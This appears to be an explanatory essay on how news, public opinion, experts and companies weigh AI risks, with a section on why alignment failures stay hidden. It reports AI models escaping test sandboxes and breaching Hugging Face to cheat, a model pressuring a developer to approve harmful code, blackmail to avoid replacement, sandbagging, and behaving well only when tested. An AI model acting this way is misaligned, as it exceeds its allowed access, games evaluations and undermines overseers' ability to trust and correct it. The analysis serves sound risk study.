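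Both groups nevertheless thought existential risks, such as the collapse of civilisation, were much less likely than economic or ethical harms but would do much more damage. But voters rated existential risks as more likely than the researchers did, and they rated deliberate misuse, such as terrorism, as both more likely and more damaging.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that the gap does not show who is right. Voters may have overreacted to vivid subjects such as terrorism, or researchers may have played down dangers that their own work creates. The team emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, and only 120 (1.5%) agreed to take part, so the respondents may not be typical of their field.

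A German comparison produced a similar result. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compares how 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, rated 71 statements with the responses from the same team's survey of the German public. With answers converted to a scale from −100 to +100, experts gave the developments an average personal risk of 19, compared with 35 for the public. They also rated them as more useful (15 against −5) and more likely to happen within ten years (25 against 13). The experts' average overall rating was still slightly negative, at −4, compared with −20 for the public.

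The public and the experts ranked the developments similarly by likelihood, with a correlation of 0.73 across the 71 statements. But some of the biggest differences concerned the most extreme outcomes. The public gave higher ratings than the experts to AI destroying humanity, escaping human control and making people lonely. The experts gave higher ratings to AI improving people's health, but also to AI discriminating by favouring certain groups of people.

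People who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, and this correlation was also stronger among the public (−0.64) than among the experts (−0.30). The affect heuristic would explain the difference if the public relies more than experts do on a general liking or dislike of AI. The difference could also arise because experts know of more cases in which a useful system is dangerous.

Whether the public seems more or less worried than experts may depend on which experts a survey includes. Both teams surveyed people who mainly study or build AI, while the Delphi panel consisted of specialists in AI risks, who gave misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The two teams' surveys therefore don't show that experts in general consider an AI catastrophe unlikely.

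People can also think human extinction from AI is fairly likely, even more likely than AI researchers do, without making it their top concern. Brauner and colleagues cite a 2023 American survey in which existential risk was not a main concern for most people, who worried more about concrete problems such as losing their jobs.

These surveys record earlier opinion, so they cannot show which risks people feared most in late 2026. Gruetzemacher and colleagues already believed in 2024 that views had shifted over the previous year, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

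### News, public opinion and expert estimates side by side

The next table uses the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository. The news shares come from the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, the public results from the American and German surveys, and the expert estimates from the Delphi study. The percentages in the last column are the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe under business as usual.

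| Domain | Share of news articles | What the public thought | What the Delphi panel estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.1% | Voters rated economic harm as more likely but less damaging than existential risk | Power centralization 18.0%, environmental harm 17%, competitive dynamics 16.6% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33.1% | Voters rated misuse as more likely and more damaging than AI researchers did | Weapons and cyberattacks 21.0% |
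| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.1% | Germans thought AI less likely to favour certain groups than AI researchers did | No risk in the top five by severity |
| AI system safety | 19.1% | Voters and Germans rated existential outcomes as more likely than AI researchers did | Dangerous capabilities 21.5%, misalignment about 17% |
| Misinformation | 19.0% | Voters who expected more damage from it also tended to expect more from a financial meltdown | False information 12.8% |
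| Privacy and security | 14.9% | Voters rated ethical harms such as privacy loss as more likely but less damaging than existential risk | No risk in the top five by severity |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.3% | Germans thought AI more likely to cause loneliness than AI researchers did | Overreliance 20th of 24 by severity |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Each news share covers a whole domain, while each expert percentage covers one risk within it, and those percentages cannot be averaged because the risks overlap. The public results show how people rated a few examples, not how many people named each domain as their main worry. The dates also differ, as the latest articles appeared about a year before the panel gave its estimates.

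A correlation coefficient would therefore be misleading. Even if every cell held a comparable number, a correlation across seven domains would have to be above about 0.75 to be unlikely to be due to chance.

Misinformation and AI system safety received nearly the same share of coverage, but the panel considered catastrophe considerably more likely from dangerous capabilities than from false information. An analyst who relied on the article counts would have no reason to treat the two domains differently.

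Malicious use ranks high in both the news and the expert estimates, but the two rankings may reflect different dangers. The domain also includes scams, fake sexual images and propaganda, while the panel's 21.0% refers only to weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm. Newspapers could have given misuse a third of their coverage mainly because of deepfakes.

The categories match most closely across sources for environmental and economic harm. In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, economic harm appeared in roughly 13 times as many articles as environmental harm. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi panel estimated an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment and a 12% chance from environmental harm. On those estimates, the amount of coverage is almost no guide to which of the two is the greater danger.

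That example also shows why the expert figures need checking. Only 34 people rated environmental harm, and a catastrophe within five years would require something like devastation across a continent or $100 billion in losses. PPC Land cites an International Energy Agency projection that data centres' electricity use will more than double by 2030. That increase is serious, but it does not by itself make a 17% chance of catastrophe plausible. The newspapers may have neglected the subject, the specialists may have overestimated the risk, or both may be true.

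### Which risks large companies acknowledge

Company reports provide another measure of attention. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of the same 24 risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none.

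Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned power centralization, competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities, which are among the five risks that the Delphi panel rated most severe. Companies did often acknowledge one severe risk, weapons and cyberattacks, perhaps because a cyberattack can directly damage the company that reports it, while a company has less reason to warn investors that it might gain too much power.

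Companies were more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it. But the companies most responsible for addressing a risk were no more likely than others to mention it. Among the listed companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Companies may manage risks they don't mention publicly, and the sample left out several leading AI developers because they were not publicly traded.

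## Why alignment failures leave few traces in public text

Companies seldom mention misalignment to their investors, and most cases probably never become public in any other way. In the best-known exception, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an unusually automated cyberattack had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models were taking a cybersecurity test when they escaped from the isolated environment OpenAI had built for them and broke into Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat.

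The breach had a named victim and a plot that fits in a headline. Most alignment failures have neither.

### Failures inside tests and companies

Developers look for alignment failures by giving a model tasks in a controlled setting and reading transcripts of what it did. The public learns of a failure found this way only if the developer or an outside tester chooses to publish it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published one such case on 4 August 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network, and AISI had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's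 Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it pressured a real software developer to approve harmful code. If AISI had not published its findings, that developer might have known only that strangers online were behaving badly.

Companies also use their most capable models internally. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed the misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Customers never deal with those agents, so they cannot complain or post about them.

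Disclosure laws also cover only severe incidents. According to Booth, California and New York require large developers to disclose a safety incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy over $1 billion of property. OpenAI therefore had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* (Collins, 2026) describes a smaller incident of the same kind that the company did not disclose promptly.

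Even a published assessment may leave out the most useful evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. That assessment was about how much AI speeds up research, but withheld evidence has also mattered in assessing misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's own account of the danger from its models. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

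### Failures without a victim

The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, it revealed that it had shut down another model, used inside the company, after the model escaped its sandbox (an isolated computing environment). An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents "have been happening for a while". Apparently no outside organization reported these escapes, whereas Hugging Face had told the public and the police about its break-in before it knew who was responsible.

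Hugging Face disclosed the attack first, so it would have become public even if OpenAI had said nothing. But news reports, and probably the incident databases, would have described it as the work of unknown criminals. A victim can report the harm, but recognising it as an alignment failure requires connecting it with a model's behaviour, and often only the developer has the transcripts.

### Failures described in technical prose

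In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes these incidents and the AISI case to poor operational security and two alignment problems: "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

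Anthropic had described both problems in earlier system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models to report their test results. There was therefore some public warning before the break-ins came to light. But the earlier cards described only a tendency in a model, not a break-in that resulted from it, and "motivated reasoning" sounds more like a flaw in an argument than a danger to other people's computers.

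Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is even harder to turn into news. It is 186 pages long, and one of its main claims concerns "unknown severe context-dependent misalignment", which means that a model might behave very badly in certain situations without the company knowing. A journalist could write a frightening story about that claim, but would first have to find it and work out what it meant.

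### Failures that look like success

The material the models took from Hugging Face helped them score higher on their test. Anyone who saw only the score would have concluded that the models were good at cybersecurity. The breach exposed the cheating because it affected another company. A model that cheats without leaving its test environment gets the same high score, but no other company has a reason to report it to the police.

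The opposite behaviour, sandbagging, is even harder to recognise. A sandbagging model deliberately does worse than it could. Anthropic's report considers the possibility that a model could sandbag much of the company's safety research by putting in slightly less effort than it appears to. The slow progress would be hard to notice because research is often slow, and there would be no single incident for a newspaper to report or a database to record.

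### Failures nobody notices

The agent that attacked Hugging Face had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Moon (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*. Anthropic took months to notice one of its own incidents. Its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company then searched for cases:

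1. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, found three incidents and reported them on 30 July.
2. In August, while it was assembling transcripts for METR, it came across a set that the first search had missed. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had caused a fourth incident in January 2026.
3. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

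The last result is evidence against there being many similar undetected break-ins at Anthropic, but it covers only one company and one type of failure. The first scan looked for signs such as web addresses, so it would have missed a model that misled its users or sandbagged without going online. The search also relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models.

The fourth incident happened in January but became public in September, so a count by publication date would show a late-summer rise caused by a search, not by more incidents.

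Tests can also fail to provoke the behaviour they are meant to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. Such a model might behave well only during tests, so its dangerous capabilities could go undetected until after release. This has already made one result hard to interpret. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the possible reasons are better training and awareness of being tested. If the reason is awareness of being tested, the problem has become harder to detect but has not shrunk.

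### Whether the quiet failures are dangerous

The lack of public text about alignment failures doesn't show that they are high-stakes. When a coding assistant rewrites a test to make it pass and its user loses an afternoon, the failure attracts little attention and does almost no harm. Ranking a risk higher merely because little has been written about it is the same mistake as ranking it lower for that reason, since both treat the amount of text as a measure of danger.

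The case for high stakes starts from what models have already done. Observers described the Hugging Face breach to Booth as the first real instance of loss of control, which researchers had long feared. The immediate damage was limited, but similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have done much more harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from far more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one. The specialists in the Delphi study evidently found such reasoning plausible even before the breach, since they put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment by late 2030 at about 17%.

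Sceptics accept that the breach happened but interpret it differently. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." In his view, it cheated at a set task but had no hostile purpose. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute pointed to weak engineering. She told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure, and that this one was never truly sealed because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Anthropic at first explained its own break-ins in a similar way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company wrote to Congress that they were best understood as a result of the configuration error and were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from the letter.

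Woodward is probably right that "rogue" wrongly suggests the models rebelled, but an alignment failure does not require a rebellion. OpenAI's models broke into another company to improve a test score, which OpenAI did not intend. Better security would have stopped them this time. That is a good reason to improve security, but it is little evidence of what the models would do if they found another way out.

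Formal assessments have so far rated the risk as low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., October 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also judged the risk low, but accepted that misaligned reasoning could in theory occur without being obvious in the company's evaluations. The August 2026 report again judged the expected harm from known misalignment to be low.

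Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that this last conclusion was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

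Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. Anthropic's report lists a related limitation, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how reassuring it is that nobody has seen anything worse. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) judged the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Five months later, Anthropic discovered that an early version of the model had broken into a real system in January. The incident happened in a test and caused no catastrophe, so METR's judgment may still have been correct, but the public record did not include the incident at the time of the review.

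The absence of visible problems is stronger evidence of safety when monitoring is more likely to catch them. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model is dangerously misaligned, and then months pass with no sign of it. If monitoring would have caught the problem 90% of the time, the suspicion should fall to about 1% (0.1 × 0.1 ÷ (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9)). If monitoring would have caught it only 20% of the time, the suspicion should fall only to about 8%. These figures are invented, but they show why people who have seen the same incidents can reach very different conclusions if they disagree about how well the monitoring works.

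Anthropic's assessments also covered its own models as of July 2026, while the Delphi panel considered all AI over the following five years. The risk could be low today and 17% by 2030 without either group being wrong. "Low" is also imprecise. Many people would use it for both a one in 100 chance and a one in 10,000 chance of the same accident, although the first means 100 times the expected harm.

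### Plenty of coverage for dramatic scenarios

The press does cover misaligned AI. When Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in a fictional scenario to stop an engineer from replacing it, the story spread around the world. Newspaper readers are also familiar with predictions of human extinction and AI takeover. The claim that alignment failures are undercounted therefore needs to be tested against this coverage.

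The Hugging Face breach can be compared with a disclosure in Anthropic's August report. Developers train models partly by grading their output, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic disclosed that its training had exposed this written reasoning to grading pressure, "quite a lot" in the words of Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A model under such pressure may learn to write reasoning that graders like, whether or not it reflects what the model will do. Safety staff who read the reasoning for signs of bad intentions would then learn less from it.

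| | Hugging Face breach | Reasoning exposed to grading |
|---|---|---|
| How it became public | The victim's announcement, then OpenAI's | A subsection of a 186-page report |
| Known harm | One company breached, with limited consequences | None identified |
| Why it could matter | Showed that capable models can escape a test | Could weaken a method for detecting misalignment in later models |
| Signs of attention | A Reuters story within a day, other national and technology press, a Senate hearing | Specialist commentary |

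The breach clearly drew more attention than the grading problem, though no count of the articles about each seems to exist. Reuters published *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's disclosure. Ten weeks later, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee about the breach and wider patterns in the behaviour of AI agents, at a hearing whose title began with "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The grading problem appeared in Mowshowitz's newsletter, whose readers follow AI closely, in a list that also included training on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

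The breach partly deserved the greater attention it received, because somebody had broken into a real company and the grading problem may turn out to have no effect. But the grading problem could plausibly matter as much or more. If the written reasoning has become less trustworthy, every later assessment that relies on it is weaker, including any that finds a model safe. One pair of cases cannot establish a general pattern, and press attention might match the hazard more closely in a different pair.

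Counts of alignment failures are almost certainly too low, because many cases stay inside companies and some took a long time to find. Article counts could overstate the hazard in one month and understate it in another, because the subject gets steady speculation and sudden bursts of reporting on its most dramatic cases. A ranking weighted by attention might put misaligned AI near the top in the weeks after a breach and well down the list a few months later, even though the models would be no safer.

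The same coverage also skews the picture of the danger. An official who has read only about rogue agents might fund stronger containment, which would do nothing about a model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms on tests) or one whose reasoning has become a poor guide to its actions.

### Extinction stories and concern about present harms

Some critics also argue that dramatic coverage of extinction risk distracts people from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, then asked how worried they were about various risks.

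The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate ones. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about the end of humanity.

Experiments like these isolate the effect of a headline well because readers are assigned headlines at random. They are less informative about the effect of reading such headlines for years. Hoes worded the conclusion carefully in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

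*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for the argument that discussing existential risk distracts from immediate harms, since attention to those harms has held steady or even grown while the discussion has continued. But both might have grown because AI became a bigger subject, so immediate harms might have received even more attention if existential risk had not been discussed.

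Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to see themselves in a story about the whole species. If so, extinction could get a large share of newspaper articles but a much smaller share of posts and public comments, and its rank would depend on which of these an analyst collected.

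### How a ranking can displace a risk

People can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, so a survey respondent can answer "very worried" to every question. In a ranking, however, one risk can move up only if another moves down.

Suppose an agency has money to work on three risks and chooses them by the number of articles about each. These figures are invented:

| Risk | Articles before a dramatic incident | Articles after it |
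|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted scams | 900 | 900 |
| Biased hiring software | 700 | 700 |
| Undetected alignment failures | 500 | 500 |
| AI takeover | 400 | 1,000 |

Before the incident, the agency funds work on scams, hiring and undetected alignment failures. Afterwards, takeover moves from last to first in its ranking, and undetected alignment failures drop to fourth and lose their funding. Nobody is less worried about these failures than before, and newspapers publish as many articles about them. A survey like the one Hoes and Gilardi ran would detect no distraction.

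There is much less research on how institutions respond than on how individuals do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the effects of describing AI in human terms, cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. The review leaves the question open, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

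A dramatic incident can also bring money and staff to related problems that get less attention. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic reported the first results of the search that eventually covered 481 million transcripts. If the breach helped prompt that search, it helped uncover a failure that had gone unnoticed since January.

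## What public concern can tell a risk assessor

Public concern is useful evidence about AI risks, even though ranking those risks by how much people worry about them can go badly wrong. People outside companies and government sometimes find harms that official checks missed. They also object to things that a count of deaths or lost money leaves out.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the 2010s the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits. A small error, such as a missing signature, could lead it to demand a whole year's payments back, and many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. The authority also used a program that learned from past cases to give applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

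Parents and their lawyers fought the decisions for years with little success. In 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began publishing investigations. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and the government resigned in January 2021. Allaham and colleagues mention the scandal when they argue that risk assessors should use news coverage, because journalists are independent of the companies that build AI systems.

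Some officials knew about the problem before the press did. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, and that year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised it to compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. The reporting therefore mattered at least as much for forcing the government to act as for discovering the harm.

The reporting showed that many families had been seriously harmed, but not how many. By early 2021 the usual estimate was about 26,000 parents, more than 100 times the number of families in the ombudsman's report, and the government has since recognised many more victims. Those totals came from official files and parents' applications for compensation. Even they do not give an error rate, which would require checking a random sample of all the authority's decisions.

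It is also unclear how much of the harm AI caused. The families whose case first reached the press came under suspicion because an anti-fraud team was investigating their childcare agency, not because of a risk score. For years, Dutch courts also upheld the demands for full repayment. Classifying the whole scandal as algorithmic discrimination would overstate the program's role.

Reporters can measure how often a harm occurs themselves if they get the right records. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores that a program called COMPAS had given to more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. It then checked who was charged with a new crime in the next two years. Among those who were not, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. The program's maker replied that a given score predicted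 reoffending about equally well for both groups. ProPublica and the company disagreed about what counts as fair, but they could argue from the same figures.

### What experts overlook

Specialists have blind spots too. Allaham and colleagues point out that researchers and developers judge risks from their profession's perspective, while some harms appear only when a system reaches its users. They also report a concern that companies assessing their own products will focus on problems that are easy to fix. Specialists in rich countries, where most assessments are made, might not think to ask how a chatbot answers medical questions in Hausa.

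News coverage only partly corrects these limits. Allaham and colleagues began with about 1.2 million articles from 21,383 outlets, but filtering the outlets and dropping articles they could not retrieve left 42,853 articles from 168 websites, all in English. *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws publish in Dutch, so a search like this would have missed their investigations until an English-language outlet covered them. Reports from users and journalists are still useful for adding risks to the list that experts assess.

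### Consent, fairness and control

Paul Slovic, one of the psychologists who studied dread, argued in his 1987 review that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, and that it includes legitimate concerns experts usually leave out. People care whether they agreed to a risk, whether it is distributed fairly and whether they can control it.

Suppose two programs each wrongly cost 100 people €1,000 a year. One is an investment app whose users accepted a clear warning. The other is run by a benefits agency, and claimants cannot refuse it. Both cause losses of €100,000 a year, but people could reasonably object more to the second program without believing that it does more financial damage.

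However, expressions of concern mix such objections with beliefs about the facts. The people who ranked nuclear power first disliked having the risk imposed on them, but many also expected a disaster to kill far more people than official studies predicted. An angry post about the benefits program gets the same sentiment score whether its author knows the true error rate and considers it unjust or thinks the rate is 50 times higher than it is.

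### Sunstein and Kahan on public fear

Cass Sunstein, who described probability neglect, thinks the public's factual mistakes are serious enough that governments should rely on experts. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) reviewed Slovic's research and concluded that policy should follow statistical evidence rather than ordinary people's judgments. In a 2005 book he argued that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders", and proposed giving more power to expert agencies that compare costs with benefits and are shielded from political pressure.

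Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, replied that many of the fears Sunstein calls irrational express people's values. Through what they call cultural cognition, people tend to form beliefs about danger that fit their view of how society should work. Someone who trusts markets and established authority, for example, may see regulation of industry as an insult to both, and so tend to think that industry is safe. They argue that expert cost-benefit analysis removes factual errors but also stops the law from reflecting people's views of a good society. They concede that keeping those views out might be the best defence of Sunstein's plan, since it could protect the law from divisive fights over whose values the state endorses.

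The two sides also disagree about what emotion does. Sunstein treats it as a quick and often misleading substitute for careful thought. Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, treats it as a way of perceiving what matters, drawing on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's idea that emotions are judgments of value. Anger, for instance, can be an accurate response to disrespect. The Dutch parents' anger fits this description well, because the authority had called them fraudsters as well as taking their money. Kahan claims only that the law should sometimes take such feelings into account, and he thinks that education and discussion can change them.

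Ten years after the exchange began, the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016) described it as "old but continuing" and traced a well-known experiment on numeracy back to it. Christiansen and Hallsson (2017) describe the experiment in *Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk*. Participants had to decide from the results of a fictional study whether a skin cream helped, which required comparing proportions. If 200 of 300 users and 80 of 100 non-users improved, the cream seems to do harm, even though more users than non-users improved. Fewer than half of the participants answered correctly, and those who were better with numbers did better.

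Other participants saw results about whether gun control reduced crime. They usually found the correct answer if it suited their politics and got it wrong if it didn't. Skill with numbers helped a great deal in the first case, but little or not at all in the second.

This is a problem for Sunstein's account. If people disagreed about risk because they thought too quickly, the best reasoners should agree most, but in this experiment they were the most divided. Surveys of opinion on global warming and fracking have found the same pattern. But the participants were answering a factual question, and many got it wrong because of their values, so the experiment does not show that their answers were themselves values.

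According to *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006), Sunstein argued that cultural cognition is largely a product of bounded rationality (the limits on people's time, information and ability to think things through), so the beliefs it produces deserve no more respect than other biased beliefs. Kahan and Slovic answered that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing public perceptions on those grounds.

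Christiansen and Hallsson largely reject the claim that democracies should treat beliefs about risk as values. They also note that on subjects without a cultural conflict, such as food colouring or radiation from mobile phones, people who know more science tend to agree with the experts, as Sunstein would expect. But they think his choice between values and blunders is too simple, because a demand to restrict something combines a belief about its danger with a view of how much that danger matters. Someone who wants to ban a technology with a tiny risk may have the facts right and care a great deal about avoiding that harm.

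They suggest that governments should ideally respond to the preferences people would have if they had the facts right. Nobody can observe those preferences directly. Sunstein would estimate them from what people pay to avoid a risk, or from the extra wages they demand for dangerous jobs. Christiansen and Hallsson object that the usual biases also affect what people say they would pay. Some people refuse to put a price on avoiding a risk, and analysts typically discard their answers.

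Both sides of this dispute are considering cases where experts broadly agree on the facts. Experts do not agree about the risk of an AI catastrophe, as the gap between the forecasting tournaments and the Delphi panel shows. An assessor therefore cannot call a member of the public mistaken merely for being more worried than the forecasters or less worried than the panel. Christiansen and Hallsson think public views may help to decide policy when science leaves such questions open. But their argument is about who should choose how cautious to be, and the public's worry does not make either estimate more likely to be right.

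### The claim of people who bear the risk

Some people would give the public a say even if its beliefs about risk were no better than guesses. A common idea in political theory is that a policy is legitimate only if everyone subject to it could reasonably accept it. People whose benefits, jobs or safety depend on an AI system have a claim to help decide which of its dangers to address first, much as a patient can refuse an operation without knowing more medicine than the surgeon.

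Risk assessors have a strong reason to consult the people affected by a risk, but counting articles or comments is a poor way to do so because it leaves out the many who never write in, whose claim to be heard is just as good.

Claims to protection can also conflict. Suppose an agency can afford to prevent either ten deaths from a risk that people fear or 100 deaths from one they have barely heard of. If it chooses the feared risk, 90 more people die. The people left unprotected had a claim too, and nobody asked them to accept the trade. An elected government might still make that choice, but it should know how many deaths each option would prevent.

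### When news tone agreed with estimates of job automation

The arguments so far for listening to the public do not depend on its concern being an accurate measure of harm. However, *News Sentiment as a Dynamic Predictor of Job Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), suggests that the tone of news can be accurate, at least about jobs. Bouquet, Sheffi and Kaboli used two million articles from the *New York Times* and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) to score how exposed 873 jobs are to automation by AI.

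One language model found articles about automation and matched them to about 2,000 work tasks, such as weighing parcels. Another estimated the probability that each article was positive, neutral or negative in tone. A task's score is the average tone of its matching articles over two years, with more weight given to closer matches. A job's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by how often workers do each task. Judicial law clerks ranked as the most exposed and dishwashers as the least.

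The researchers then compared their job scores with those from earlier studies. The table shows the correlations.

| Earlier study | *New York Times* only | AFP only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to AI (Felten and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Suitability for machine learning (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Exposure to robots (Paolillo and colleagues) | −0.46 | −0.35 | −0.49 |

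The correlation of 0.67 is impressive for a method that needs no panel of experts, and it accounts for about 45% of the variation between jobs. But the score's correlation with the measure from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who also tried to measure which jobs AI could do, is only 0.12, which accounts for just over 1%. The news source matters too, since AFP alone gave a much weaker match with Felten and colleagues' measure than the *New York Times* did.

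The result is even less relevant to ranking risks by negativity, because of how Bouquet and colleagues defined their tone score:

tone score = 1 − probability of positive − probability of negative = probability of neutral

The researchers wanted to give less weight to opinionated articles. An article with an 80% chance of being neutral therefore scores 0.8, while one with an 80% chance of being negative can score at most 0.2. As a result, a job is rated as more exposed when the articles about it are calmer. The researchers also corrected for the number of articles about each task, so heavy coverage does not raise the score either. The study therefore does not test negativity or volume, the two measures that a sentiment-weighted ranking combines.

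A simpler explanation for the agreement may be that newspapers write about legal and office work in a drier style than manual work, whether or not the subject is AI. A measure of dry writing would then match any study that found office jobs exposed to AI and correlate negatively with studies of robots, which mostly threaten manual jobs. Researchers could test this by scoring articles that cover the same tasks but have nothing to do with automation.

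Even if the method works for jobs, there are two reasons to expect it to fail for rare catastrophes. Reporters can describe software that already does parts of people's work, such as drafting legal memos, and they cover hundreds of occupations, which gives an analyst many cases to compare, but they cannot report on an AI catastrophe that has not happened. News about automation may also help cause it, as Bouquet and colleagues suggest, because executives read the news and do not want to fall behind their competitors. News about a possible catastrophe does not tend to cause one, and might prompt precautions that make it less likely.

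The jobs study's scores could also be compared with other estimates of exposure, though not with records of actual job losses. For a catastrophe, the only comparison is with expert estimates that disagree widely. Exposure is also less ambitious to measure than expected harm, since it describes only which jobs AI might affect.

### Which question each kind of evidence answers

An assessor has to find out whether a harm exists, how large it is and how much people mind it, for example when a hypothetical benefits agency uses a program to check 500,000 families for fraud.

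One verified complaint from a family is enough to show that a harm exists. Forty articles about the same complaint would add no evidence of it, though they might encourage other families to come forward.

To find out how large the harm is, the agency could pick 1,000 families at random and ask independent staff to recheck their cases. If the staff found that the agency had wrongly accused 20 of them, the estimated rate would be 2%, or about 10,000 families in all. With a sample of that size, the true number would probably be between 6,500 and 15,000. For harms that have not happened yet, assessors have to rely on expert estimates instead, which are much less certain.

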